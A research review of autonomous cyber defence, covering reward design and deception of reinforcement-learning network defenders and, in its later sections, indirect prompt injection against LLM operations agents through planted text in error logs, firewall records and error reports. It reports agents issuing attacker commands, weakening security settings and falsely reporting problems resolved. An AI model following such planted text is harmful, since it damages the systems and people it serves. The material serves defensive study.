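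The standard-reward defenders also performed poorly. They lost an average of 0.99 points per step, or about 99 per episode, mostly by restoring machines. Every entry in Kiely and colleagues' results did better against the same attacker, and the best lost about 11 per episode. Bates and colleagues used the default training settings throughout. The two simulators aren't identical, but the gap suggests that careful tuning can matter more than the choice between these rewards. Even the sparse-reward defender restored a machine in two steps out of three, which would make a real office network unusable.

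### Changing priorities without retraining

A network owner's priorities can change during an attack. A hospital may at first care most about keeping patient records available, then about keeping them confidential once it learns that the attacker is copying them. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) tested a way of adjusting a trained defender to such changes.

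They added an authentication server, a database server and a front-end server to CAGE 2 and left all three out of the standard reward. A defender trained on that reward had no reason to protect them. Mujtaba and colleagues then built a second policy, which favours actions that protect whichever property the operator chooses, and mixed the two:

π(a | o) = (1 − α) × π_RL(a | o) + α × π_align(a | o)

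Here π_RL is the trained policy, π_align is the protective one, and α is a parameter between 0 and 1. In an adaptive version, α is normally 0 and switches to 1 when the defender detects an attack affecting one of the relevant servers. Defenders retrained with a bonus for protecting the servers provide a comparison.

The table gives results for confidentiality on the 16-machine network, over 200 steps. "Harm" is a weighted measure of damage to the three servers, in which confidentiality counts for 60%.

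| Defender | Steps with a protective action | Standard reward | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only monitors | 0% | −3,199 | 0.61 |
| Trained on the standard reward | 0% | −588 | 0.61 |
| Mixed, α = 0.5 | 53% | −991 | 0.29 |
| Mixed, α = 1 | 100% | −3,648 | 0.27 |
| Adaptive | 52% | −970 | 0.28 |
| Retrained with the largest bonus | 90% | −723 | 0.27 |

The maximum setting barely reduced harm further and left the rest of the network worse off than if the defender had only watched. The 100% figure is also less impressive than it looks, because the protective policy is designed to choose the actions that this measure counts. Harm is the more useful measure. On harm, adaptive switching did about as well as retraining, but it left the rest of the network somewhat worse off.

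Mujtaba and colleagues argue that retraining becomes ineffective on larger networks. With 46 machines, this was true for availability, which involves all three kinds of server. Retraining cut the harm only from 0.59 to 0.48, while adaptive switching cut it to 0.08. But the adaptive defender's standard reward was −11,206, well below the unadjusted defender's −2,102 and also below the −8,343 of a defender that only monitored. For confidentiality, the two methods gave almost the same harm and reward at that size.

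The adaptive version also reacts late, since it switches only after an attack has affected a server. Switching in response to earlier warning signs might help, but it would also cause more false alarms. The approach is practical because staff can adjust the setting during an incident, when they don't have time for retraining.

### Making the simulator more like a network

Hicks and colleagues divide the difference between simulation and reality into two parts. The "virtualisation gap" covers how well the simulated machines, users and attackers resemble real ones. The "modelling gap" covers how the designer turns the network into observations, actions, time steps and rewards, and it would remain even if the simulation copied a company's network perfectly.

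They mainly recommend that the virtual network include ordinary users and attackers that vary their methods. Without users, a defender can learn to stop attacks by blocking everyone. They also warn against "magic" observations that no real monitoring tool could supply, such as a field that reliably shows whether a machine is compromised.

Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024), in *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*, found that the CAGE 2 defender always sees the attacker's actions by default. They varied the chance of detection and found that this affected the defender's performance. In one setting, which they considered realistic, the defender had a 50% chance of noticing a new user account and a 5% chance of noticing a new session. They warn that a defender trained with the wrong detection rates may fail on a real network, and suggest giving it alerts from existing detection tools, including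 false alarms. The CAGE 2 attackers also have no actions that falsify what the defender sees.

The workshop also recommended actions that correspond to real operations, take realistic amounts of time and can overlap. In CAGE 2, restoring a machine takes one step, the same as a quick look at it. Designers should block actions that are impossible in the current state, so that training doesn't waste time on them. They should train the defender several times from different random starting points, and report which machines the attacker reached and what the defender did, as well as the reward.

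Hicks and colleagues also favour sparse rewards, but this isn't independent support for the findings in *Beyond Rewards*, because Hicks and Bates worked on both papers.

### Whether anyone would allow these actions

Oesch and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory make the more basic objection that researchers have done little to find out whether the simulated actions would work in practice, whether security policies would permit them, or whether they are the right ones to automate. For example, a defender could do well in CAGE 2 but be of little use to a company that requires a manager's approval before anyone wipes a server.

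The objection is strong against Restore, the action that the CAGE 2 defenders in Bates and colleagues' study relied on most. It is weaker against Isolate. Microsoft's commercial product already isolates workstations and disables accounts automatically, so some organisations clearly permit those actions. Tholl and colleagues' action set is closer to current practice in this respect, although it still includes Restore.

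The survey by Vyas and colleagues found limited evidence that trained defenders work outside their simulators. Hicks and colleagues cite a British defence programme that had some success in moving a defender from a simulator called PrimAITE to PalisAIDE, which runs on virtual machines and physical hardware. The move took a great deal of engineering.

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes moving defenders from a simulator to a virtualised network. The researchers trained the defenders in the simulator because training on virtual machines would have taken too long, then evaluated them on the virtualised network with both hostile and neutral activity. A translation program converted network events into the form the defenders had learned from, and converted their decisions into commands for the machines. An error in that program could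 make a well-trained defender act on the wrong machine. Most of the earlier work the researchers found had tested defenders only in the simulator.

Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, moved trained attacker policies between four platforms, including emulated networks, without retraining them. Performance carried over fully between closely matched environments. In a harder case, the win rate fell from 60.5% in the training environment to 45.2% after the move. Defenders face a different task, however, because an attacker needs only one route that works, while a defender also has to avoid disrupting legitimate users.

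Successful transfer would answer only part of Oesch and colleagues' objection, because the owner of a real network might forbid an action even if it works. A company could test this by letting the defender propose actions for a few months without carrying them out, while staff record which ones they would have approved. The results would show which actions to automate and which to remove before retraining the defender.

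## Deceiving a learned network defender

A real intruder, unlike the attackers in CAGE 2, may try to falsify what the defender observes. Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019) tested such deception before the first CAGE challenge. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, they trained defenders for a software-defined network, in which a central program called the controller sets the routes for all traffic. Such a network suits an automated defender because the defender can view the whole network and cut off machines through the controller.

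### A defender for a network of 100 machines

The network had 100 machines and 172 links. It ran in an emulator, managed by controller software that companies also use on real networks. The attacker started with a handful of machines. To reach its target, a critical server, it had to take over every machine along the way.

At each step the defender received 272 bits: one for each machine, showing whether the attacker held it, and one for each link, showing whether it worked. Han and colleagues didn't build a detector to supply the first kind. They assumed one that caught 90% of compromises. The defender could isolate and patch one machine, reconnect one, move the critical server to a prepared alternative, or do nothing. Its reward at step t was

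r = 1 − α × (U ÷ N) × β^t − C × r_c × β^t − M

N is the number of machines, U is the number that can't reach the critical server, and C is the number newly compromised, each of which carries a penalty of r_c. M is the penalty applied if the defender moved the server. α and β are at least 1, and a β above 1 makes the same loss count for more at later steps, which encourages a quick solution. The reward was −1 if the server was compromised or the defender tried an impossible action.

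Without interference, the defenders learned the best strategy. Against an attacker who knew of 34 machines, this meant isolating four machines and preserving 92 of the 100. Against one who knew of 51, it meant isolating five and preserving 82.

### Four chosen errors per step

Han and colleagues considered four ways to corrupt the training. The attacker could alter about 5% of the rewards, picking those that most increased the defender's training error. It could falsify the machines' status at random, choose the false readings that led to the lowest reward, or choose those that made the defender least likely to take the best next action. The last method worked best in preliminary tests, so the main experiments used only that one. Han and colleagues did not publish the figures from those tests, so the ranking is weak evidence of which method works best.

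The attacker couldn't inspect the defender's model, so it first trained a stand-in on the part of the network it knew. Each time the network reached a new state s′, the attacker worked out the best next action a′. It then tried changing the status of one machine after another, from clean to compromised or vice versa, and used the stand-in to estimate how far each change lowered the value of a′. It was looking for the change δ that minimised Q(s′ + δ, a′), where Q is the estimated long-term value of an action. The defender received the falsified state and learned from it.

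The attacker could falsify the readings of only a few machines. In the strongest version, it could make any of eight clean machines look compromised and either of two compromised ones look clean, with at most two false readings of each kind per step, or four bits out of 272. When the attacker knew of 51 machines, it compromised the critical server in almost 100% of the runs. Against weaker versions, the defender often lost some machines but not the server.

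Random errors were far less harmful. The detector missed one compromise in ten even without an attack, and Han and colleagues saw no obvious effect as long as it caught at least 75% of compromises. A designer who tests a defender only with random sensor errors will therefore overestimate how well it withstands deliberate ones.

The attack also worked when the stand-in and the defender used different learning algorithms, so keeping the model secret is not enough. Keeping the network's layout secret helps more, since attackers who knew more about the layout generally did more damage.

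### Reversing the false readings

Han and colleagues proposed a countermeasure they call inversion, which treats a few readings in each state as false. The defender's training program searches the readings from all the machines for the changes that would most raise the value of the action that currently looks best. It then trains the defender on the corrected state, with or without the original.

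Under the strongest attack, the server was compromised in almost 100% of runs without inversion and in less than 30% on average with it. Inversion helped even when the program assumed one or three false readings of each kind instead of two. When there was no attack, the defender usually still learned the best strategy.

Checking every machine at every step made training much slower. The search also starts from the action that looks best in a state that may already be false. If the attacker has changed which action looks best, the correction could reinforce the wrong one. Han and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about inversion and planned around it. The defender still lost a critical server in up to 30% of runs, which is a poor result.

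### True records that mislead

It is also unclear how an attacker could change the readings. Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021) raise this objection in *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense*, which introduces FARLAND, a system for training network defenders built by the research organisation MITRE and the US National Security Agency. They name Han and colleagues' work as an example of the problem. They argue that an organisation can protect its logs and traffic data with cryptography, and that an attacker strong enough to alter them on a large scale would hardly need to fool the defender.

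The objection is convincing for machines the attacker doesn't control, which made up eight of the ten whose data Han and colleagues' strongest attacker could falsify. It is weaker for the other two, because an intruder with full control of a laptop can falsify a log entry before the laptop signs and sends it. The signature then proves only which laptop the entry came from.

Molina-Markham and colleagues consider indirect manipulation more realistic. The attacker behaves misleadingly on machines it has taken over, and the monitoring system records that behaviour accurately. The attacker might copy files between machines as ordinary staff do, or replace a program with a fake one so that employees' requests fail and the failure counts rise.

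Suppose the defender thinks there is a 10% chance that an intruder controls a certain machine. Bursts of file copying occur in 50% of steps on a compromised machine and 5% on a clean one. After one burst, the defender's estimate rises to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.045), or 53%. If the intruder copies files only as often as ordinary users do, a burst is equally likely on either kind of machine, so the estimate stays at 10%. However, stealing the same data then takes ten times as long.

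A more ambitious attacker would first decide which observations would push the defender towards the wrong behaviour, then calculate which actions on its own machines would be most likely to produce them. Molina-Markham and colleagues outline how to do that calculation but leave a full investigation to later work.

### The ten-machine experiment

Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley (2021) also report a test of a simpler deception in *Network Defense is Not a Game*. On a simulated network of ten machines, an attacker tried to find and steal a sensitive file. At each step the defender picked a machine and either isolated it or moved it to a new or existing "honey network". A honey network is a decoy full of fake machines and files, where the defender can watch an intruder without risk to the real ones.

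The defender observed counts of events on each machine, such as file copies, web requests, remote logins, scans and failed requests. It earned more reward for trapping the attacker in a honey network than for isolating the attacker, and was penalised for isolating or moving a benign machine.

The best defender learned to let an attacker using standard techniques steal a fake file, and the defender's average reward approached 1. The attacker then added actions that looked like those of ordinary users. With the same algorithm and settings, the defender failed to learn a suitable strategy, and the attacker stole the real file most of the time.

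The experiment shows that deception can prevent a defender from learning, but not that it would fool one that had already learned well, because the deceptive attacker was present while the defender was learning. This is narrower than Molina-Markham and colleagues' conclusion that simple deception is enough to defeat such defenders. The failure may also have been partly due to tuning. One of the other algorithms, with a badly chosen learning rate, let the attacker steal the file most of the time even without deception, and settings that work against an attacker that doesn't use deception may not work when it does.

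### Misleading a defender in training and in operation

An attacker can deceive a learned defender during training, which is a form of poisoning, or during operation, which is a form of evasion. The harm from poisoning continues after the attacker has left, while evasion lasts only as long as the attacker keeps producing misleading observations. The two also require different access.

| Method | What the attacker needs |
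|---|---|
| Falsify observations during training | Write access to the data the defender learns from |
| Behave misleadingly during training | Control of a machine on a network where the defender is still learning |
| Plant a backdoor | Access to the model or its training before the owner installs it, and a way to produce the trigger later |
| Falsify observations during operation | Write access to live monitoring data, at the right moments |
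| Behave misleadingly during operation | Control of a machine on the defended network, and some knowledge of how the defender reacts |

Most research defenders train only in a simulator, so an intruder on the company's network can't corrupt their training directly. The intruder might still affect it through the data used to build the simulator. FARLAND's designers suggest fitting the simulated users to real logs and traffic. If an intruder was already active when the company recorded that data, the simulator could present the intruder's habits as normal behaviour.

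A learned defender may also come from its supplier with a backdoor already in it. *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vyas, 2025) studies backdoors in systems trained by reinforcement learning. They can get past standard validation, as Kaspersky's date-triggered backdoor did. A company that buys a trained defender could watch it perform well for months without learning whether it contains one.

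The timing of an attack during operation matters as well as its content. *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment* (2025) presents a method for finding which observation, falsified at which step, most harms a trained system. Its test case is CyberStrike, a strategy game built for the purpose. A designer could use the results to decide which observation channels to protect first.

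Burbano, in *WIP: Steerability of Autonomous Cyber-Defense Agents by Meta-Attackers*, analyses a stronger attacker, who has already compromised part of the defence agent and tries to steer the rest. The purpose is similarly to identify the components that would give an attacker the most influence, so that the owner can harden them.

### Strong defenders against new attackers

Recent experiments test trained defenders against attackers that also learn. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) gives the CAGE 2 attacker two new actions. One floods a machine with traffic, which can distract the defender. The other is a stealthy break-in that the defender's routine monitoring detects 10% of the time instead of 95%. The flood is an example of indirect manipulation, because the traffic is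 real and the records of it are accurate.

The attacker trained against two strong defenders and earned rewards for each stage of its progress towards the operational server. One defender was Cardiff University's winning entry in the CAGE 2 competition. Against this defender, the two standard attackers never disrupted the server, but the learned attacker disrupted it in about two-thirds of all steps, even without the new actions. The competition, which used fixed opponents, had not revealed this weakness.

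The other defender, KEEP, withstood the learned attacker until the attacker gained the new actions. Potteiger and colleagues then retrained KEEP against a mixture of the learned attacker and the two standard ones.

| New attacker actions | Steps with the server disrupted, before retraining | After retraining | Average reward before | Average reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | −42 | −36 |
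| Flooding | 43% | 0% | −392 | −21 |
| Stealthy break-in | 71% | 8% | −758 | −55 |
| Both | 63% | 0% | −894 | −40 |

Retraining slightly reduced KEEP's performance against the standard attackers. Its average reward fell from −15 to between −18 and −25 against B-line, and from −17 to between −19 and −22 against Meander.

The recoveries are impressive, but Potteiger and colleagues tested the retrained defender against the same learned attacker it had trained with. A new attacker trained against the retrained defender might find another weakness. Somebody also has to think of the new actions first and design the stages by hand.

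### Detecting unfamiliar situations

A defender could also check whether its training covers the current situation. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Neema and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2025 defender that does this in CAGE 2. That defender uses a behaviour tree, a branching set of checks and actions that it works through at every step, with learned policies making some of the choices. One check is whether the network is still in the range of states seen in training. The tree also includes a "safe action" that restores the system to a safe state, presumably for when the learned policy is unreliable.

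Such a check should catch a kind of flood that never occurred in training, but it is less likely to catch an intruder who imitates ordinary users, because similar behaviour did occur in training.

False alarms also matter. If a defender acts once a minute and the check wrongly flags 1% of ordinary steps, it will flag about 14 steps a day. If each one leads to a restore, the check itself will cause serious disruption. An attacker who learned what the check flags as unfamiliar could also trigger restores on purpose, as spoofers trigger automatic blocks. For machines that many people depend on, raising an alert or handing control to a person would be safer.

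### Working out the attacker's moves

Samaddar and colleagues added a component that infers the attacker's most recent action and its target. It compares the defender's observations before and after a step, taking the defender's own action into account. The paper calls this prediction, although the attacker has already taken the action.

Training has three stages. In the first, one neural network compresses the change between two observations into a short code, and another learns to reconstruct the second observation from the first, the defender's action and the code. If the reconstruction succeeds, the code must contain whatever the defender's action doesn't explain, which is mainly the attacker's move. In the second stage, another network learns to produce these codes, and the third stage translates them into named actions.

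| Attacker | Action identified correctly, with the exact machine | With only the group of machines |
|---|---|---|
| B-line | 95% | 99.8% |
| Meander | 78% | 97% |
| Switches from Meander to B-line partway | 84% | 96% |

B-line is the easiest to follow because its route is the most predictable. Even knowing just the group is often useful, because the defender can then tell whether the attacker has moved from the user machines to the servers.

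The last stage of training needs a record of what the attacker actually did. The simulator can supply one, but a real network can do so only during a staged attack by the company's own testers. None of these attackers tried to mislead the component. The component reads the same observations that a deceptive attacker would manipulate, so a successful deception could give the defender a confident but wrong account of the attack.

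A sudden rise in large reconstruction errors could be a sign that the attacker has changed its behaviour, even if the defender can't identify the new behaviour. Errors of two or more bits occurred in about 0.5% of predictions against Meander and 2.7% against the attacker that switched. Samaddar and colleagues explain that switching took the network into states outside the training data.

### How far the results apply to real networks

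The exact success rates are of little use for predicting what would happen on a company's network. Han and colleagues gave their defender a complete map and a clean yes-or-no reading for every machine, and the later experiments used networks of only 10 or 13 machines. Potteiger and colleagues note earlier work showing that a CAGE 2 defender can perform much worse when its machines are listed in a different order or connected differently. Such a defender may fail on a real network even if nobody tries to deceive it.

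More realistic training is slow. An episode on FARLAND's emulated network took about ten minutes with ten machines and could take over two hours with 100. The ten-machine experiment used roughly 120,000 simulated episodes for each defender, which would take more than two years to run one after another on the emulated network. Researchers can run many copies in parallel, but they will probably still do most of the training in simulators.

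The attackers had advantages too. Potteiger and colleagues' attacker trained for 1.25 million steps against the defender it would later face, whereas an intruder on a live network would get one attempt, with security staff watching. But someone who can buy the same commercial defender can practise on it privately, and Han and colleagues' attack used a stand-in for the defender and worked without a copy of it.

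Field evidence is limited. In 2024, Oesch and colleagues wrote that autonomous cyber agents were still not used in practice. Potteiger and colleagues describe learned defenders as increasingly adopted, but ran their own tests in a simulator. None of these studies records an attack on a learned defender protecting a live network.

In network defence too, a few well-chosen false or misleading observations can probably do more harm than many random ones. A network's owner can make them harder to produce by comparing records from different sources. If a laptop reports no file transfers while the network switch beside it counts gigabytes leaving, the laptop's record deserves less trust. This helps against a falsified log but not against an intruder whose real traffic looks ordinary.

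The owner can also limit what a deceived defender can do. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) warn in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that intruders who use a network's own legitimate tools and disturb its telemetry can make automated defences overreact. A planned extension of FARLAND would restrict its defender to changes that preserve fixed rules about where traffic may go, such as a rule that two parts of a network must stay separate. Such a rule would stop the defender from connecting an infected laptop to the payroll servers, even if the laptop appeared healthy.

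## Operations agents misled by false error records

The attackers who misled learned network defenders needed control of a machine on the network or write access to its monitoring data. Misleading an operations agent, a language model that investigates and repairs faults in a computer system, requires less access. Error logs often record part of a failed request, so a stranger can get misleading text to the agent by sending a request that fails.

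### From alert to repair

Cloud companies already sell operations agents. *AI Ops Agents Are a New Class of Attack Surface* names Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent and Amazon's AWS DevOps Agent, which sort incidents by urgency, search logs, and propose or carry out repairs.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, divide an agent's work into three stages. First, an alert prompts the agent to act, for instance when a website returns too many errors in a minute, though some agents respond to a user's complaint or run on a schedule. The agent then investigates over several rounds. In each round, it requests some of the system's telemetry and decides what to look at next. Telemetry includes logs (text records of single events), metrics (measurements over time, such as memory use) and traces (records of a request's path through the system's programs). Finally,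 the agent submits a diagnosis and a proposed repair. A member of staff may carry out the repair, or another agent may run the commands directly.

Suppose an online shop starts returning errors. An operations agent might check memory use, find nothing unusual, read the web server's log, notice that requests to the payment program are timing out, and recommend restarting that program. The agents that Pasquini and colleagues tested could run commands as well as read telemetry, so they could install software and change security settings. Those actions can do far more damage than misfiling an email.

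### Why error logs contain strangers' text

An engineer looking into a burst of failed logins needs to know which user names people tried, so the software records them. For similar reasons, other common logs contain text written by outsiders.

| Record | What the system itself supplies | What a stranger supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Failed login | Time, error code | The user name |
| Request for a missing page | Time, error code | The address requested, the browser's description of itself |
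| Trace of a request | Duration, programs involved | The address requested |
| Errors per minute | The count | No text, but a stranger can raise the count |

These records are accurate. If somebody types a paragraph of false technical advice into the user-name box, the log correctly records that no user of that name exists. Protecting the log against tampering therefore doesn't prevent this attack. The usual precautions against "log injection", in which an attacker breaks a log's format to forge or hide entries, don't prevent it either, because it leaves the format intact.

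### A false diagnosis in 180 trials

The planted text in Pasquini and colleagues' attack gives a false but plausible cause for the errors and recommends a repair that would weaken the system. The agent is looking for a cause and a repair, so it accepts the explanation and chooses the harmful repair itself. This is a form of indirect prompt injection, but the text reads as information rather than an order. Pasquini and colleagues call it "adversarial reward-hacking", after the tendency of AI systems to take shortcuts that earn a reward without doing the intended work.

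The researchers tested it on three demonstration applications: a social network, a shop and a hotel booking service. They used two agent designs, ReAct and Flash, which also supervises the agent's workflow and lets it learn from past failures. Each design ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker wanted one of three harmful repairs: adding a malicious source of software, downgrading a program to a version with known security flaws, or weakening a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials.

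A trial counted as a success if the agent submitted the attacker's repair within 35 rounds. Another language model judged whether the agent's repair matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 verdicts they checked by hand. The attack succeeded in 90% of trials.

| What varied | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
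| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Harmful repair | Downgrade 93%, each of the others 88% |

The hotel application gave outsiders the fewest ways to plant text. Their text reached only its traces, as part of a requested URL, where the encoding of spaces and symbols garbled it. The attack still worked in 82% of trials, although the paper's separate count of 13 failures in 60 gives 78%. The shop's agents failed to read the planted text more often than the social network's agents did, probably because the shop produced much more telemetry that outsiders couldn't influence.

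Ordinary prompt injections, which order a model to drop its instructions or play a role, failed every time, even though the agents trusted bad advice. Pasquini and colleagues tried ten of these injections, three times each, on the combination that had been easiest to attack. In just over half of the runs, the agent recognised the text as malicious and suggested countermeasures. In most of the others, it ignored the text.

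The 90% figure has two important limits. First, the applications had no real fault, and the attacker's own failed requests set off the alert, so the planted explanation did not have to compete with a true one. An attacker could get the same advantage by acting when nothing else is wrong. Second, much stronger models have since replaced the two tested, a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025. GPT-4.1 resisted somewhat better than GPT-4o, so later models may do better still.

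Making the agents more resistant may not be enough if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success and the attempts were independent, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of twenty attempts would succeed (1 − 0.9^20). The attacker also doesn't always need to trigger an alert. When agents using Flash and GPT-4.1 ran on a schedule instead of in response to alerts, the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 runs.

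### True details in a false diagnosis

Many organisations let an agent propose repairs but require a person to approve them. Pasquini and colleagues found that agents made this check harder by adding true details to the false diagnosis. In one run, the agent looked up the web server's exact name and version, which the planted text hadn't mentioned, and blamed the errors on that version.

A reviewer who checks the version number will find it correct and may trust the rest of the diagnosis more. But the server would have that version number whether or not it was causing the errors, so the number is not evidence for the diagnosis. A better check could prove the diagnosis wrong, such as sending the same requests to an isolated copy of the server with the proposed repair. The agent's report could also show the source of each claim. A reviewer would probably hesitate if the only source for the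 supposed cause was the user-name field of a failed login.

Some engineers doubt that reviewers look this closely. In slides for SREcon, a conference on keeping online services running, Budichenko (2026) writes that human review "doesn't work" because people rubber-stamp AI suggestions. This is a practitioner's judgement, not a measurement, and Budichenko still advises against letting agents take high-risk actions without approval.

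### Replacing strangers' text with labels

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which removes outsiders' text from telemetry before the agent reads it. This is practical because programs write most of their telemetry in fixed patterns, and an agent can usually diagnose a fault without the exact words a visitor typed. The same defence wouldn't work for a model that summarises web pages, because the outsiders' text is what it has to summarise.

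Before the agent goes into service, a program explores the application and submits a unique marker wherever an outsider can enter data. It then searches all the logs, metrics and traces for the marker, including encoded versions of it. An outsider can fill any field where the marker appears.

For each kind of record that contains such a field, the program prepares a template that separates the outsider's text from the rest. If the record has a strict structure, the program can derive the template directly. For looser text, a language model writes a matching pattern from five versions of the record, each with different random characters in place of the marker. The program tests the pattern and, if it fails, sends it back to the model for correction.

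When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield compares each record with the templates and replaces the outsiders' text with neutral labels. A failed login with a long false diagnosis in the user-name field becomes "User#12 is not registered". The same text always gets the same label, so if one user name causes 500 failures, the agent can still link them. Staff can read the original records.

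The program produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel service and 132 for the shop. When the researchers repeated their attacks, none succeeded.

This is a good result, but the test favoured the defence. AIOpsShield finds the fields with the same exploration tools as the attack, so any field those tools missed would have been absent from both the attack and the templates. An attacker with a better search might find such a field. Pasquini and colleagues reply that the defender has the advantage, because the application's owner can read its source code and add entry points that AIOpsShield missed.

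To test whether the defence impaired normal work, a Flash agent attempted 12 tasks involving real faults, with no attack, three times each with the defence and three times without. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 of 36 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. But the agent failed every run of five tasks even without the defence, so those tasks couldn't show any harm. There were also only two kinds of fault, a wrongly configured network port and a missing database user, and neither depended on what a visitor had typed. If a booking form crashes whenever a surname contains an apostrophe, the label would hide the one detail that explains the crash, though staff could still find it in the original log.

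### What the labels miss

AIOpsShield depends on finding every field that outsiders can fill. Even a thorough search can become outdated when a new version of the application adds a log message, so the owner should repeat the setup with each release. Some records may have no structure that a template can capture, and a pattern written by a language model may fail on unusual text. Pasquini and colleagues recommend checking the patterns by hand. The 2025 version of *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* said the defence would keep all outsiders' text out of the telemetry, while the later version says only that it "potentially" would.

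The defence also covers only telemetry. It doesn't protect an agent from misleading text in users' complaints, or from the output of a tool that an attacker has compromised. The labels also leave error counts visible, so a stranger can still cause thousands of real errors in one part of a system and send the agent looking for a fault there, much as an intruder can mislead a learned network defender with real activity.

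*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes an agent that investigates intruders in a cloud system, makes a similar distinction between trusted and untrusted fields. It separates facts that the cloud provider records from names that an outsider may have chosen, such as the name of a stored file. The prototype applies this distinction only when it picks which details to follow from one record to the next.

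Simple limits on each field could catch some of what the templates miss. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recommend checking an agent's tool results for unexpected fields, wrong data types and oversized text. A forty-word user name would fail a length check, even if its contents were plausible. They also suggest watching for data that turns into instructions, but this is less likely to catch a false diagnosis, which may contain no instructions.

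### LogJack's comparison of eight models

In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested newer models than Pasquini and colleagues did. The benchmark contains 42 texts in realistic cloud records; 32 contain a planted command and 10 are harmless. Each of eight models acted as a debugging assistant with access to the records and tools for running commands. The test system intercepted the commands, so none took effect. Each model was tested on each text five times, which gave 160 attack trials per model under each set of instructions.

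The table compares a general instruction, to investigate and fix problems, with one that also banned carrying out repairs. The last column refers to the general instruction.

| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued it despite the ban | Recognised the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 9% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 9% |
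| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 72% |

The choice of model clearly matters, but the results don't mean that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was safe. It issued other dangerous commands in 19% of the attack trials and in none of the trials with harmless records, which suggests that the planted text still influenced it. Shah draws the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, but less convincingly, because Opus issued dangerous commands in 16% of attack trials and 18% of harmless ones. It may just have been too ready to act. Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of harmless trials, which makes it dangerous even without an attacker.

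Recognising an attack didn't always prevent harm. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised a planted command as suspicious, removed the part that would have sent data to an outside address, and issued the rest, which changed a setting on a production system. Disguise also mattered. GPT-4o resisted one crude attack in all five trials but followed another, which cited an invented company procedure, in all five. This fits Pasquini and colleagues' finding that agents reject obvious orders and accept text that looks like routine advice.

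Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 96% of the time in one study and 52.5% in the other, but these rates aren't directly comparable. Pasquini and colleagues tailored each text to the application and counted any equivalent repair as a success, while Shah used a fixed set of texts and counted only exact copies of the planted command.

Banning repairs worked well for every model except Llama, but it also stops the agent from fixing faults at once, which is its main advantage over a person. Shah measured only the commands the models issued, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models' written reports still recommended the attacker's repair to staff.

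### Why commercial filters missed the attacks

Several companies sell filters that scan a model's input for prompt injection. In Shah's test, Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught 1 of the 32 attacks and Google's Model Armor caught none. Amazon's filter didn't inspect the results returned by an agent's tools, so it never examined the records. An open-source filter caught one attack and wrongly flagged one harmless record.

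According to Shah, all the filters detected the same texts when they appeared without the surrounding log. Timestamps, error codes and program names apparently made the attacks look like ordinary operations text. Pasquini and colleagues similarly found that two of the three filters they tried, including one from Microsoft, missed every planted diagnosis, and the third caught 15%.

These filters rarely flagged clean records, so they do little harm as an extra precaution. But they missed nearly every attack of this kind, so they are not enough to make an agent safe. Shah reported the weakness to Google, which replied that bypasses of its AI safety filters fall outside its reward programme for security flaws.

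### Tests on working agents in 2026

The closest thing to a test on current agents comes from Tenet Security, which sells protection for them. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the company's experiments with Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. Sentry has to accept reports from visitors' browsers, so an outsider can submit a false one. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the reported errors, the agent could run the attacker's code with the developer's permissions.

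Tenet reported an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* says the test code ran at more than 100 real companies and that Sentry responded with a content filter. The agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. Shah's ban on repairs probably worked better because a model can obey it without having to identify untrustworthy data.

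In August, Tenet demonstrated a similar attack through Cloudflare's firewall logs, as Coker (2026) reports in *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*. The firewall blocked a hostile request and recorded its text word for word. When an analyst asked an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent read the text, redirected the company's internet domain to the attacker and reported the problem as resolved. The firewall had worked correctly, but its log passed the attacker's text to an agent that could take more powerful actions than the firewall could.

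This attack worked in nine of ten attempts against Claude Code. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to nearly 100%. Coker also repeats Tenet's estimate that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. The estimate seems to be based on how many use Cloudflare or the monitoring service Datadog, but a company is exposed only if it also gives an agent access to the logs and permission to act.

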